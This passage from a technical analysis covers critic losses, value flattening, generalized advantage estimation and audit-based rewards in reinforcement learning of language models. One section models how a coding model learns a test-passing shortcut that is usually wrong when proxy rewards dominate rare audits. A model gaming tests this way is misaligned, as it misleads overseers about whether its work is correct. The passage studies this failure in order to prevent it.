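Training converts each target into a set of weights uᵢ on the same bins and minimizes the *cross-entropy*, −Σᵢ uᵢ log qᵢ. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, compare several ways to choose the weights. *Two-hot* splits the weight between the two centers on either side of the target so that their average equals the target. With centers at 0 and 1, a target of 0.3 puts 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. *HL-Gauss* spreads the weight more widely, using a bell curve around the target. If Δ is the width of a bin, τ the width of the curve and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

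uᵢ ∝ Φ((cᵢ + Δ/2 − Y)/τ) − Φ((cᵢ − Δ/2 − Y)/τ)

and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

The cross-entropy is smallest when each qᵢ equals the average of uᵢ over the targets. With two-hot weights and a range that covers all targets, the best prediction is therefore exactly the mean, 0.3, unlike with the Huber loss. The gradient is also limited. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on it for each kind of loss. For squared error, the bound is proportional to the error, which is 99.7 for an audited success. For HL-Gauss, the corresponding factor is Σᵢ|uᵢ − qᵢ|, which never exceeds 2. The paper's experiments on ordinary regression suggest that the benefits of this loss come from easier optimization, not from the extra information in a full distribution.

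Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss clearly beat squared error across 60 Atari games, while two-hot did worse than squared error. They also tested noise directly. When they added random amounts to the rewards in a fixed dataset of Atari play, up to a maximum of 0.1, 0.3 or 1, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. In another test, they varied the randomness of the games themselves. Normally, their games repeated the previous action with a probability of 25%, whatever the agent chose. HL-Gauss was better than squared error under these conditions and about equal when the games were deterministic. (One figure caption states the opposite, but the main comparison, which used the random version, agrees with the text.)

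These results are encouraging, since audits also add randomness that the critic can't predict. But even the strongest added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.29 per reward, compared with 5.5 for the zero-filled reward, and it was spread evenly instead of being concentrated in one rare value. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the critic evaluated a fixed policy, so some of it seems to come from handling a target that moves during training.

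### Tests in language-model critics

*Start Classifying* applies these losses to PPO for language models. It trains the open math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and changes only the critic's output layer and loss. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Critic's loss | Average success rate | Problems solved at least once |
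|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot (all weight on the nearest bin) | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Two-hot | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss also raised the average of a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 15.3% to 17.2%. The gains are modest and depend on the settings. With a bell curve 2.7 times as wide, the first model's average fell to 16.5%, not far above its average with squared error. Every output in these runs had a score, so no target was larger than the true reward, and we can't tell from the results how the losses would handle a target of 100.

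The settings would have to change. *Start Classifying* uses 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1. A target of 100 is so far outside this range that the reference code in *Stop Regressing* would divide zero by zero. If a program clipped such targets to the top of the range instead, the critic would learn a value of about 0.003.

Stretching the same 101 bins to cover 0 to 100 causes a different error. Half of the bell curve around a target of 0 now falls below the lowest bin, and rescaling the remaining half shifts its average upwards. With the usual curve width of three quarters of a bin, a target of 0 counts as 0.68, and the best critic predicts 0.98 instead of 0.3. *Start Classifying* adds its margin of 0.1 on both sides to keep the curve from being cut off. The equivalent range here, −10 to 110, makes the error negligible. Imani and colleagues prove more generally that the average is off by at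 most half a bin if almost none of the curve lies outside the range. Half a bin is 0.59 here, so this bound alone would allow an error nearly twice the true value of 0.3.

Proxy-filled rewards need an even wider range, because a correction can produce any target from −99 to 100. With about a hundred bins, each bin is at least 2 wide. One-hot weights could put proxy scores of 0 and 1 in the same bin and erase the difference between them, while two-hot and HL-Gauss would preserve it as a small shift in weight.

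Classification still has the step-size dilemma, even with suitable bins. Suppose there are two bins, at 0 and 100, and the critic has to learn that the upper one has a probability of 0.003. If q is its current estimate of that probability, each update adjusts the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). An audited success raises the log-odds by about α, and every other output lowers them by αq. No single update is large any more, but the downward ones are tiny. To keep the typical error in the predicted value at 0.1, α has to be about 0.22, and halving a small error then still takes roughly 1,000 outputs, as it did with squared error.

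## How well critics of language models track value, even with full rewards

With full auditing, a critic gets the true reward of every output and never sees a target of 100. Its accuracy in this setting is a rough upper limit on the same critic's accuracy with rare audits. Several teams have measured this accuracy on math problems, where a program can easily check every final answer. Ordinary critics predict fairly well which problems a model will solve. They are much worse at recognizing which steps of a solution raise or lower the chance of a correct answer, even though that is the main reason to predict a value at every token.

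### Checking a critic against repeated continuations

Testing a critic requires knowing the true value of a half-written solution. This is easy to estimate for a language model, because the model can continue the same unfinished text many times and the fraction of successes can be counted. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, ran 256 such continuations from each step of a solution, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They used PPO to train two open models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on school and competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

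For the larger model on competition problems, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference value at first, and the share rose to only about 65% during training. The critic often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail and low values to ones that were almost certain to succeed. The team also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic gave its highest value to the best step about as often as random guessing would.

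The critic's error also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic can rely on memory for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. Yet late values should be easier to estimate, because the model has often settled on an answer by then. Averages over a few continuations do become more accurate at later steps.

Yet these critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 against the reference values, which developers would normally take as a sign of a good critic. The two results are compatible because most steps barely change the chance of success, so most of the variation in value is between problems. Suppose the values have a variance of 0.12 between problems and 0.02 within solutions. A critic that predicts value from the problem's difficulty alone would explain 0.12/0.14, or 86%, of the variance, but it couldn't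 rank two possible next steps.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic gets the direction of change right. It compared the critic's predictions with reference values at nine points along each solution, estimating each reference value from 128 continuations. The PPO critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the reference values 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one example, the model wrongly claims that an equation has only one solution. The chance of success drops by 0.992 at that step, while the critic's prediction rises by 0.036. Many changes in the full test were much smaller, so noise in the reference values lowers any critic's agreement. That noise can't explain why agreement fell during training.

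### What replacing the critic gains

Continuations that measure value this well can also replace the critic. In VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model writes nine extra continuations from each step of a solution, and their average reward is the estimated value of that step. The advantage of every token in a step is the change in estimated value from before the step to after it. The policy is never trained on the continuations themselves.

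VinePPO reached a higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems, and the gap was larger on the harder set. It also beat GRPO and RLOO, two critic-free methods whose baselines come from other outputs to the same prompt. Each training step took longer than PPO's (583 seconds instead of 312 for the 7B model, and 380 instead of 80 for the 1.1B model), but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed 2.8 times fewer steps with the 7B model and 9 times fewer with the 1.1B model. Its accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine.

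The VinePPO paper attributes the gain to better values, but the methods also differ in two other ways. The PPO runs used the critic only as a baseline, because that setting did best in the paper's search, while VinePPO uses the difference between the values of neighboring steps. VinePPO also uses many more rewards, since a ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations, each of which must be scored.

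That makes the method a poor fit for expensive rewards. At an audit probability of 0.01, fewer than one of those 90 continuations would be audited on average. In the running example, the average of nine zero-filled rewards is 0 in 97% of cases and at least 11 otherwise, so it is useless for estimating a value of 0.3.

### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on math problems. They compared the critic's predictions with reference values estimated from 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in 64 outputs. The reference values often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The paper calls this *value flattening*.

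Part of their explanation follows from the critic's loss. Suppose an output has T tokens, the critic predicts v₁, …, v_T, and the final reward r is the target for every token. Let v̄ be the average prediction. Each error then has two parts:

vₜ − r = (v̄ − r) + (vₜ − v̄)

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − r) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero by the definition of v̄, which leaves

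(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − r)² = (v̄ − r)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the output, so the loss penalizes any differences between them. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and the output succeeds, the loss is 0.36 + 0.047 = 0.407. A critic that predicted 0.4 at all three tokens would have a loss of 0.36.

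Despite the variance penalty, a critic whose predictions change during a solution can have a lower total loss than a flat one. Suppose every solution has a 50% chance of success until a visible choice halfway through decides the result. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 in the first half and 1 or 0 in the second. Its loss is 0.125, half of which is the variance penalty. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has no variance penalty, but its loss is 0.25. The penalty therefore leads to a flat critic only while the critic can't recognize the choice in the middle, or if it memorizes individual outputs. A critic that recognized each training output from its first few words could predict the final reward throughout, with a flat profile and a loss of zero.

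Li and colleagues' measurements would fit either explanation. During training, the PPO critic got better at distinguishing successful outputs from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each output.

Their other explanation is that the critic's features overlap heavily for tokens of the same text. They found that neighboring tokens had very similar gradients and that the similarity fell with distance. A loss on every token therefore sums many nearly identical updates, which moves neighboring predictions together.

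They also trained critics in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there, so the critic's predictions can be compared with the true values. As the grid grew, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. This shows that flattening also happens outside text. However, the amount of training stayed the same while the number of squares increased, so some of the effect may come from too little data per square.

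### Training the critic on a few positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each output. Outputs of at least 6,144 tokens get another at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's training doesn't change.

This reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions, after subtracting each output's average. The new critic trains at these same positions, so the figures may overstate the improvement somewhat. The policy's average accuracy on seven sets of math problems also rose to 45.6%, compared with 37.6% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the gain over PPO was only 2 points.

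The results support the explanation based on neighboring tokens more than the one based on the variance penalty. Training on eight positions worked about as well as training on three, but most of the benefit disappeared with 16 or 64. Three random positions gave an accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. This isn't surprising if the positions were drawn uniformly from the whole output, because their average loss is then a noisy estimate of the loss over all tokens. The benefit seems to depend on fixed, well-separated positions. Covering the end of the output also matters. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and 18.3% of outputs were repetitive instead of 1.1%.

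### The same loss with audited rewards

The identity holds for any final reward, so we can substitute the zero-filled reward:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − Zr/p)² = (v̄ − Zr/p)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

For an unaudited output, Z is 0 and the right side is v̄² plus the variance. Both terms are smallest when every prediction is 0, so training on the output pulls all its token values toward zero. This happens even for the 99% of correct outputs that are unaudited.

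During a correct proof, a critic's predictions might rightly rise from 0.3 to 0.9. With full auditing, the target is 1, and the pull on each prediction is proportional to its distance from the target. The early prediction gets an upward pull of 0.7 and the late one an upward pull of 0.1. When audits are rare and the proof isn't audited, the target is 0 and the pulls are 0.3 and 0.9 downward, so the more accurate late prediction falls the most. If the proof is audited, the target is 100 and the pulls are 99.7 and 99.1 upward. Because these are almost equal, the update mainly raises predictions across the whole proof and gives very little information about which part of the proof made the difference.

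These updates are still correct on average, because successful outputs pass through good intermediate states more often than failed ones do. The critic has to learn the differences between states from this pattern alone, and rare audits make it very hard to detect. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. With full auditing, the difference reaches twice its standard error with about 46 outputs from before the step and 46 from after it. With zero-filled rewards, it takes about 8,000 outputs from each.

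With the proxy-filled reward, the predictions flatten toward the proxy score m, because an unaudited output pulls all its values toward that score. If the proxy wrongly accepts a solution, even the tokens after the fatal mistake get a target of 1, and only a rare audit, which gives a target of −99, corrects their values.

Noise also outweighs the critic's actual mistakes in each update. *EasyPPO* points out that the average squared gradient of a linear last layer, like the expected squared error, splits into the critic's squared mistake and the variance of its target. If a critic predicts 0 when the true value is 0.3, the mistake accounts for 30% of the total with full auditing, but only 0.3% with zero-filled rewards.

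### Critics that write before they score

This evidence doesn't prove that critics have to be bad. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that part of the problem is the usual design, in which the network has to produce a value in a single pass. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, does a fixed number of sequential operations per pass. The paper cites constructed decision problems in which computing the value requires more sequential work than this, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory. This result concerns worst cases and doesn't establish that math solutions are among them.

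To test their theory, the team kept the policy fixed and trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, repeating the training ten times for each size. Larger critics were no more accurate than small ones, and results varied widely between repetitions. The lack of improvement with size fits the theory, but the variation looks more like an optimization problem, since a limit on what a network can represent would affect every repetition alike.

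Their alternative, GenAC, uses a language model that first writes an assessment of the partial solution and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate, because a value depends on who will finish the solution. The critic first imitates assessments by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward

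1 − (r − v̂)²

where v̂ is its prediction and r is the final reward of the solution. The second stage matters most. GPT-5 itself had a mean squared error of 0.129 on this task, and the 8B critic's error fell from 0.137 after imitation to 0.051 after reinforcement learning.

GenAC was better than ordinary critics at every model size, and it improved as the model grew. It was also better at picking the best of several possible next segments of a solution:

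| Candidates | Random guess | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic does better here than in Kazemnejad and colleagues' test, but it is still wrong most of the time when there are four candidates. GenAC's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on problems like those both had trained on, and 52% lower on unfamiliar problems from the AIME 2024 competition.

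The gain for the policy was much smaller. After 200 training steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six sets of math problems, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for VC-PPO, a version of PPO that trains its critic before the policy. Two further VC-PPO runs scored 51.2% and 50.9%, while the paper gives only one run for GenAC, so the true difference could be small. GenAC also needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO, while VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much, according to the paper.

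### Predicting changes instead of values

Wang and colleagues keep the single pass but change what the critic outputs. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a state is the probability of success, so each new token is a piece of evidence about the outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

V(sₜ₊₁)/(1 − V(sₜ₊₁)) = V(sₜ)/(1 − V(sₜ)) × P(aₜ | sₜ, r = 1)/P(aₜ | sₜ, r = 0)

The last fraction compares how likely the token is in successful and in failed continuations. If the value is 0.3 and the next token is twice as common in successful ones, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, and the value rises to 0.46. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. The critic in Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) therefore outputs one number fₜ per position and adds them up:

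V̂(sₜ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(f₁ + … + fₜ)))

TPPO's critic starts from its previous prediction and only has to learn the change, whereas an ordinary critic has to predict each value from scratch. TPPO trains the critic with the cross-entropy between V̂ and the final reward, so it needs no extra outputs or labels for individual steps. Since fₜ affects every later prediction, its gradient sums the errors from position t to the end.

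With the policy fixed, this critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The gap widened to 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints of full training, partly because the PPO critic got worse.

The gains in accuracy were much larger. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over seven sets of math problems rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO, and on Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 37.5% to 45.9%. TPPO also beat GRPO and two recent variants of PPO on both models. With only one output per prompt, it still gained 7.5 points over PPO on the larger model. An ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy gained less, so the new loss can't explain the whole improvement. TPPO with squared error did worse than ordinary PPO, so the method needs both changes.

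Li and colleagues trained the same 8B model and tested it on nearly the same problems, which allows a rough comparison:

| Qwen3-8B-Base | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 23.1% |
| GRPO | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| PPO with the new critic | 50.5% | 45.9% |

The starting scores are almost the same, but the two PPO results differ by 11 points, more than either new critic gained. The teams used different training problems and settings. TPPO's large gain is thus over a fairly weak baseline and might shrink with a stronger one.

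Simpler changes can help as well. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, noticed that ordinary critics often predict values outside the possible range of rewards. They pass the critic's output z through a function that keeps it inside:

V̂ = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(½ + arctan(z)/π)

This, together with Monte Carlo targets and a few changes to the policy update, let a critic-based method with one output per prompt match or beat a critic-free method with 16 when both used the same total number of outputs. In a larger test with about 40,300 math problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the final score. Giving the critic the reference answer made it even more accurate, but tasks that need an expert audit rarely have reference answers.

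*EasyPPO* instead reduces the influence of noisy prompts by dividing each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. It also makes two smaller changes. With one run per task, its best scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 15% on a coding task with graded rewards, 2% on math and 9% on a search task.

### What would have to change for audits

TPPO depends most directly on rewards of 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the true reward is binary, random audits leave the values unchanged, so the formula for the odds still holds. The problem is the loss. For an audited success with a target of 100, the cross-entropy becomes

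−100 log V̂ + 99 log(1 − V̂)

which falls without limit as V̂ approaches 1. Averaged over all audits it is still the correct loss, but a single audited success can push the critic very far. Take one prediction of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1 on the log-odds. An audited success raises the prediction to 0.9999, and it stays above 0.9 for the next 70 outputs even if all of them have a target of 0. If the expert gives graded scores instead of passing or failing an output, the value is no longer a probability of success and the formula itself fails.

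GenAC assumes a reward between 0 and 1. After an audited success, its critic would receive a reward of about −9,939 for predicting 0.3 and −9,800 for predicting 1. The paper's update subtracts no baseline from the critic's reward, so it would make whatever the critic had just written much less likely, almost regardless of the prediction.

*EasyPPO* accepts graded rewards, but its weights would bias the critic. It estimates the standard deviation from a group of outputs to the same prompt, and in the running example 95% of groups of 16 contain only zeros. It sets a minimum standard deviation for these groups, chosen to give them about twice the weight of a group with a single success, so the critic would learn a value of about 0.16 instead of 0.3.

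The bound on predictions carries over more easily, as long as the developers use the range of the true reward, 0 to 1, and not the range of the targets, 0 to 100. With a step size of 0.1 on z, an audited success then raises a prediction of 0.3 to 0.80 instead of 10.27, which is still a large error but is a possible value. Training on three positions needs no change because its loss works with any final reward, though Li and colleagues tested it only with rewards of 0 and 1. It removes redundant updates within an output, but all three positions still depend on the same random decision about whether to audit that output.

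## How generalized advantage estimation carries critic error to the policy

A critic trained on rare audits will probably be wrong for much of a run, because its targets are noisy and because critics are poor at distinguishing good steps from bad ones even when no rewards are missing. If the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors just add noise to the policy's updates. With bootstrapping, they can push the policy toward behavior that earns less audited reward, and the parameter λ controls how much they affect the updates.

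### A wrong baseline cancels

Take a single state sₜ and subtract a baseline b(sₜ) from the reward. This subtracts the following term from the average gradient for the next token, where the sum runs over every token the model could pick:

E[ b(sₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = b(sₜ) Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇ log π(a | sₜ)

By the same identity that leads to the policy gradient, the sum equals

Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0

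The proof holds even if b is inaccurate. A critic whose estimate has just jumped from 0.3 to 10.27 after an audited success makes the updates noisier, but their average stays the same.

The proof requires b to be the same for every possible token, since otherwise we can't move b outside the sum. If two tokens are equally good but the baseline is 0.2 higher for the first, training treats the first as 0.2 worse and makes it less likely.

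A baseline can also depend on the token by accident. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, prove that the baseline term cancels if the critic is fixed before the model writes the output. If a program trains the critic on a batch before computing the advantages, the baseline for an audited output already reflects that output's reward. In the extreme case, the critic has memorized the output's reward of 100, so the output's advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the audit. Computing the advantages before training the critic avoids this problem.

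### Adding up changes in the critic's prediction

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) got its name from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who used it to train simulated robots to run and to get up from the floor. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each token:

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) for t < T

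δ_T = Y − V̂(s_T)

Here T is the last token and Y is the final reward that the program uses, whether zero-filled or proxy-filled. GAE adds up these changes from token t onwards and gives later ones less weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T

With λ = 0, only δₜ remains, so the advantage for every token except the last depends entirely on the critic's predictions. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave Y − V̂(sₜ), so the critic is only a baseline. This version omits the original formula's discount on later rewards. Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models.

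We can see the critic's role more clearly by collecting the terms for each state. Let k = T − t be the number of tokens that follow token t. Then

Âₜ = −V̂(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ λ^(j−1) V̂(sₜ₊ⱼ) + λ^k Y

The weights on the critic's later predictions and on the reward add up to 1. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens to go, the reward has a weight of 0.6% and the predictions have a combined weight of 99.4%.

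### Which errors reach the policy

Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error. On average over everything that can follow token aₜ, the true value of each later state equals V(sₜ₊₁). So does the average of Y, because the audits keep the reward unbiased. The true values therefore add up to V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the true advantage, and only the errors are left over:

E[ Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ ] = A(sₜ, aₜ) − e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ λ^(j−1) E[ e(sₜ₊ⱼ) | sₜ, aₜ ]

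Su and colleagues derive a more general version with discounting. The term −e(sₜ) is the same for every token the model could pick, so it cancels like any other baseline. The sum doesn't cancel, because the choice of token determines which texts can follow, and the critic may be more wrong about some texts than others. The sum is zero at λ = 1, and it is harmless if it is the same for every possible token. Schulman and colleagues had already noted that λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

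The audit probability doesn't appear in this formula. Unbiased audits ensure that the first term is the true advantage, but they don't correct the critic's errors. If the critic stayed the same, auditing every output would leave the bias unchanged.

Su and colleagues also bound the bias. Without discounting, their bound is proportional to the critic's largest error times 1 − λ^(T−1). At λ = 0.95 this factor passes 0.99 after about 90 tokens, so for longer outputs the bound is hardly better than at λ = 0. The actual bias depends on the pattern of the errors, and some patterns have fairly mild effects. *Start Classifying* found that a critic trained with squared error overrates texts that will probably fail and underrates texts that will probably succeed. If such a critic moves every value a fraction c of the way toward the average, then for outputs of equal length the advantages shrink by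 a factor of 1 − c(1 − λ^k) but keep their sign.

A critic error that is the same in every state can still bias the policy toward longer or shorter outputs. If the critic overestimates every state by 0.2, the weighted sum of the errors at later states is 0.2 × (1 − λ^k), where k is the number of tokens that follow. This sum grows with k, so tokens that lead to longer outputs look better than they are. If the critic underestimates every state, finishing early looks better instead.

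### A critic stuck at zero

Between audited successes, a critic with a large step size predicts values close to zero. If it predicts exactly zero everywhere, the formula for GAE reduces to

Âₜ = λ^k Y

An audited success that comes k tokens later therefore counts only λ^k as much. At λ = 0.95, a reward of 100 counts as 34 for a token 21 tokens before it and as 0.59 for a token 100 tokens before it. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies the reward by 100 to make up for the missing audits, and GAE's discounting cancels that factor within 90 tokens, about a paragraph of text.

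*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a related result for critics whose predictions barely change from token to token. With λ below 1, the final reward's contribution to the average loss per token is proportional to 1/(T(1 − λ)). Its total effect is the same as applying the full reward to 1/(1 − λ) tokens and none to the rest, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, however long the output is.

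If all outputs had the same length, the policy would learn very slowly at early tokens but in the right direction, whereas differences in length can also make the direction wrong. Suppose a model can either answer in 10 more tokens with a 20% chance of success or work through the problem in 60 more tokens with a 60% chance. The quick answer gets an expected advantage of 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.12, and the careful one gets 0.6 × 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.03. Training favors the quick answer even though it succeeds a third as often.

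### A critic that has learned the proxy

With proxy-filled rewards, a critic gets a proxy score for every output and a correction for very few of them, so it is likely to learn the proxy first. Let M(s) be the expected proxy reward from state s, and suppose the critic has learned it perfectly, so V̂ = M. The later predictions then average M(sₜ₊₁), and the final reward adds the audited correction with weight λ^k:

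E[ Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ ] = M(sₜ₊₁) − M(sₜ) + λ^k E[ r − m | sₜ₊₁ ]

The first two terms are the advantage according to the proxy. The audits affect only the last one.

Suppose a model writing code must choose between solving the problem properly and writing something that merely passes the tests. The proper approach produces correct code 70% of the time and passes the tests exactly when the code is correct. The shortcut always passes the tests but is correct only 10% of the time. The proper approach therefore scores 0.6 higher on true correctness, but the shortcut scores 0.3 higher on the proxy (the tests). The table shows the expected score of each choice at λ = 0.95, before subtracting the shared baseline.

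| Tokens left after the choice | Weight of the audits | Proper approach | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The proper approach is ahead by 0.9λ^k − 0.3, which is positive only if λ^k is above one third. At λ = 0.95, the policy therefore learns the proper approach only when the choice comes within about 21 tokens of the end. A model usually commits to an approach much earlier, so it learns to take the shortcut even though its reward is unbiased. The limit rises to 109 tokens at λ = 0.99 and 1,098 at λ = 0.999.

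More generally, if the proxy scores the wrong choice higher by x and the right choice is truly better by y, the audits need a weight above x/(x + y). An audit many steps away can easily outweigh a slightly wrong proxy, but a badly misleading proxy requires an audit weight close to 1.

GAE is usually justified as a way to reduce variance, and it does reduce variance here. However, multiplying the correction by λ^k shrinks its noise and its effect equally, so each audit is no more informative than before. It only changes the balance between the audits and the proxy, which is worthwhile only if the critic's predictions already contain the information the audits would have provided.

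### How the error fades, and how critic targets slow it down

A critic that trains on the corrected rewards doesn't stay at the proxy's values forever. Suppose it has moved a fraction f of the way from M to the true values. The proper approach is then ahead by

0.6 − 0.9(1 − f)(1 − λ^k)

With f = 0.2, the policy update points in the right direction within 34 tokens of the end instead of 21. Once f reaches one third, it does so at any distance, so the critic needs to learn only part of the correction.

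With rare audits, the critic can take a while to learn even a third of the correction. Outputs that take the shortcut have a target of 1, except in the 0.9% of cases where an audit finds a wrong answer and the target is −99, so the variance of the targets is about 89. To keep the typical error at 0.1, a critic with a single prediction for the shortcut needs a step size of about 0.0002. At that step size, learning a third of the correction takes about 1,800 shortcut outputs, 18 of them audited. With full auditing, two outputs would be enough. As the policy uses the shortcut more often, more shortcut outputs are audited, which tends to correct the error, but only after the policy has learned to use the shortcut regularly.

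This estimate assumes that the critic trains on the final reward. Many programs instead use GAE to build the critic's targets, by adding V̂(sₜ) back to the advantage:

Âₜ + V̂(sₜ) = (1 − λ) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ λ^(j−1) V̂(sₜ₊ⱼ) + λ^k Y

The critic's target then consists mostly of its own later predictions. At λ = 0.95, the reward makes up 0.6% of the target for a state 100 tokens from the end. Information from the audits has to travel backwards from the end, about 20 tokens at a time. For a simple critic that stores one prediction for each position in a 1,000-token output, halving the error at the first token takes about 70 times as many updates with this target as with the final reward, at the same step size.

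Targets that contain the critic's own old predictions can also hide its errors. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic on such targets with λ = 0.99, its explained variance against them quickly approached 1 because they were easy to fit, but the policy's training stayed unstable. Switching the critic's targets to the final reward made training faster and more stable, and explained variance fell to a plausible level.

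### VC-PPO

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case of critic error damaging a language model. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on competition math with long written reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With two common settings, λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model, the model's outputs became much shorter soon after training began, and its test scores fell.

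Yuan and colleagues trace this to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. When used as a critic, it predicts lower values early in an output than later, so the differences δₜ are mostly positive. They found that advantages were inflated for early tokens, and they argue that this made the model favor early tokens and stop sooner.

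The error formula suggests a slightly different mechanism. When the critic's value for an early state is too low, it inflates the advantage of every token the model might choose there, and this error cancels on average. The remaining error comes from later states. The critic predicts higher values as the text gets closer to looking finished, so tokens that wrap up the answer get higher estimated advantages than tokens that continue the reasoning. This would cause the same collapse in length, but through the pattern of errors across later states rather than the inflated advantages at early ones.

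Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. It first trains the critic on outputs from a fixed policy, with the final reward as the target, until the critic's predictions settle. During the main training, it then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the reward reaches every token undiminished, but keeps a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

With a context of about 8,000 tokens, these changes raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 41.9. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8 at that length. The paper also reports a gain from 5.6 to 49.0, but the run that scored 49.0 had a context of about 16,000 tokens.

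The critic's early training seems to matter most. With it but without separate values of λ, the model scored 29.4. A separate test of different λ values for the policy, with λ = 1 for the critic, gave these results:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

The run in the last row has the same score as the run without separate values of λ, and the two also match on a science test. This suggests that the run without separate values used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows that a lower λ helps the policy, but not that a lower λ harms the critic.

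A critic can avoid the worst of this without long training. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains language models on multi-turn tasks with sparse rewards, found that starting the critic at a constant prediction of 0.1 was enough to prevent collapse. The formula for GAE makes this plausible. If the critic always predicts c, the expected advantage is λ^k(V(sₜ₊₁) − c). With c = 0, every success favors short outputs, whereas with c near the average success rate, weaker choices get negative advantages, which removes the incentive to finish early regardless of quality. Thirty audits are enough to estimate an average success rate of 0.3 to within about 0.1, so this remedy is practical even when audits are rare.

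### Does an arbitrary value function add bias?

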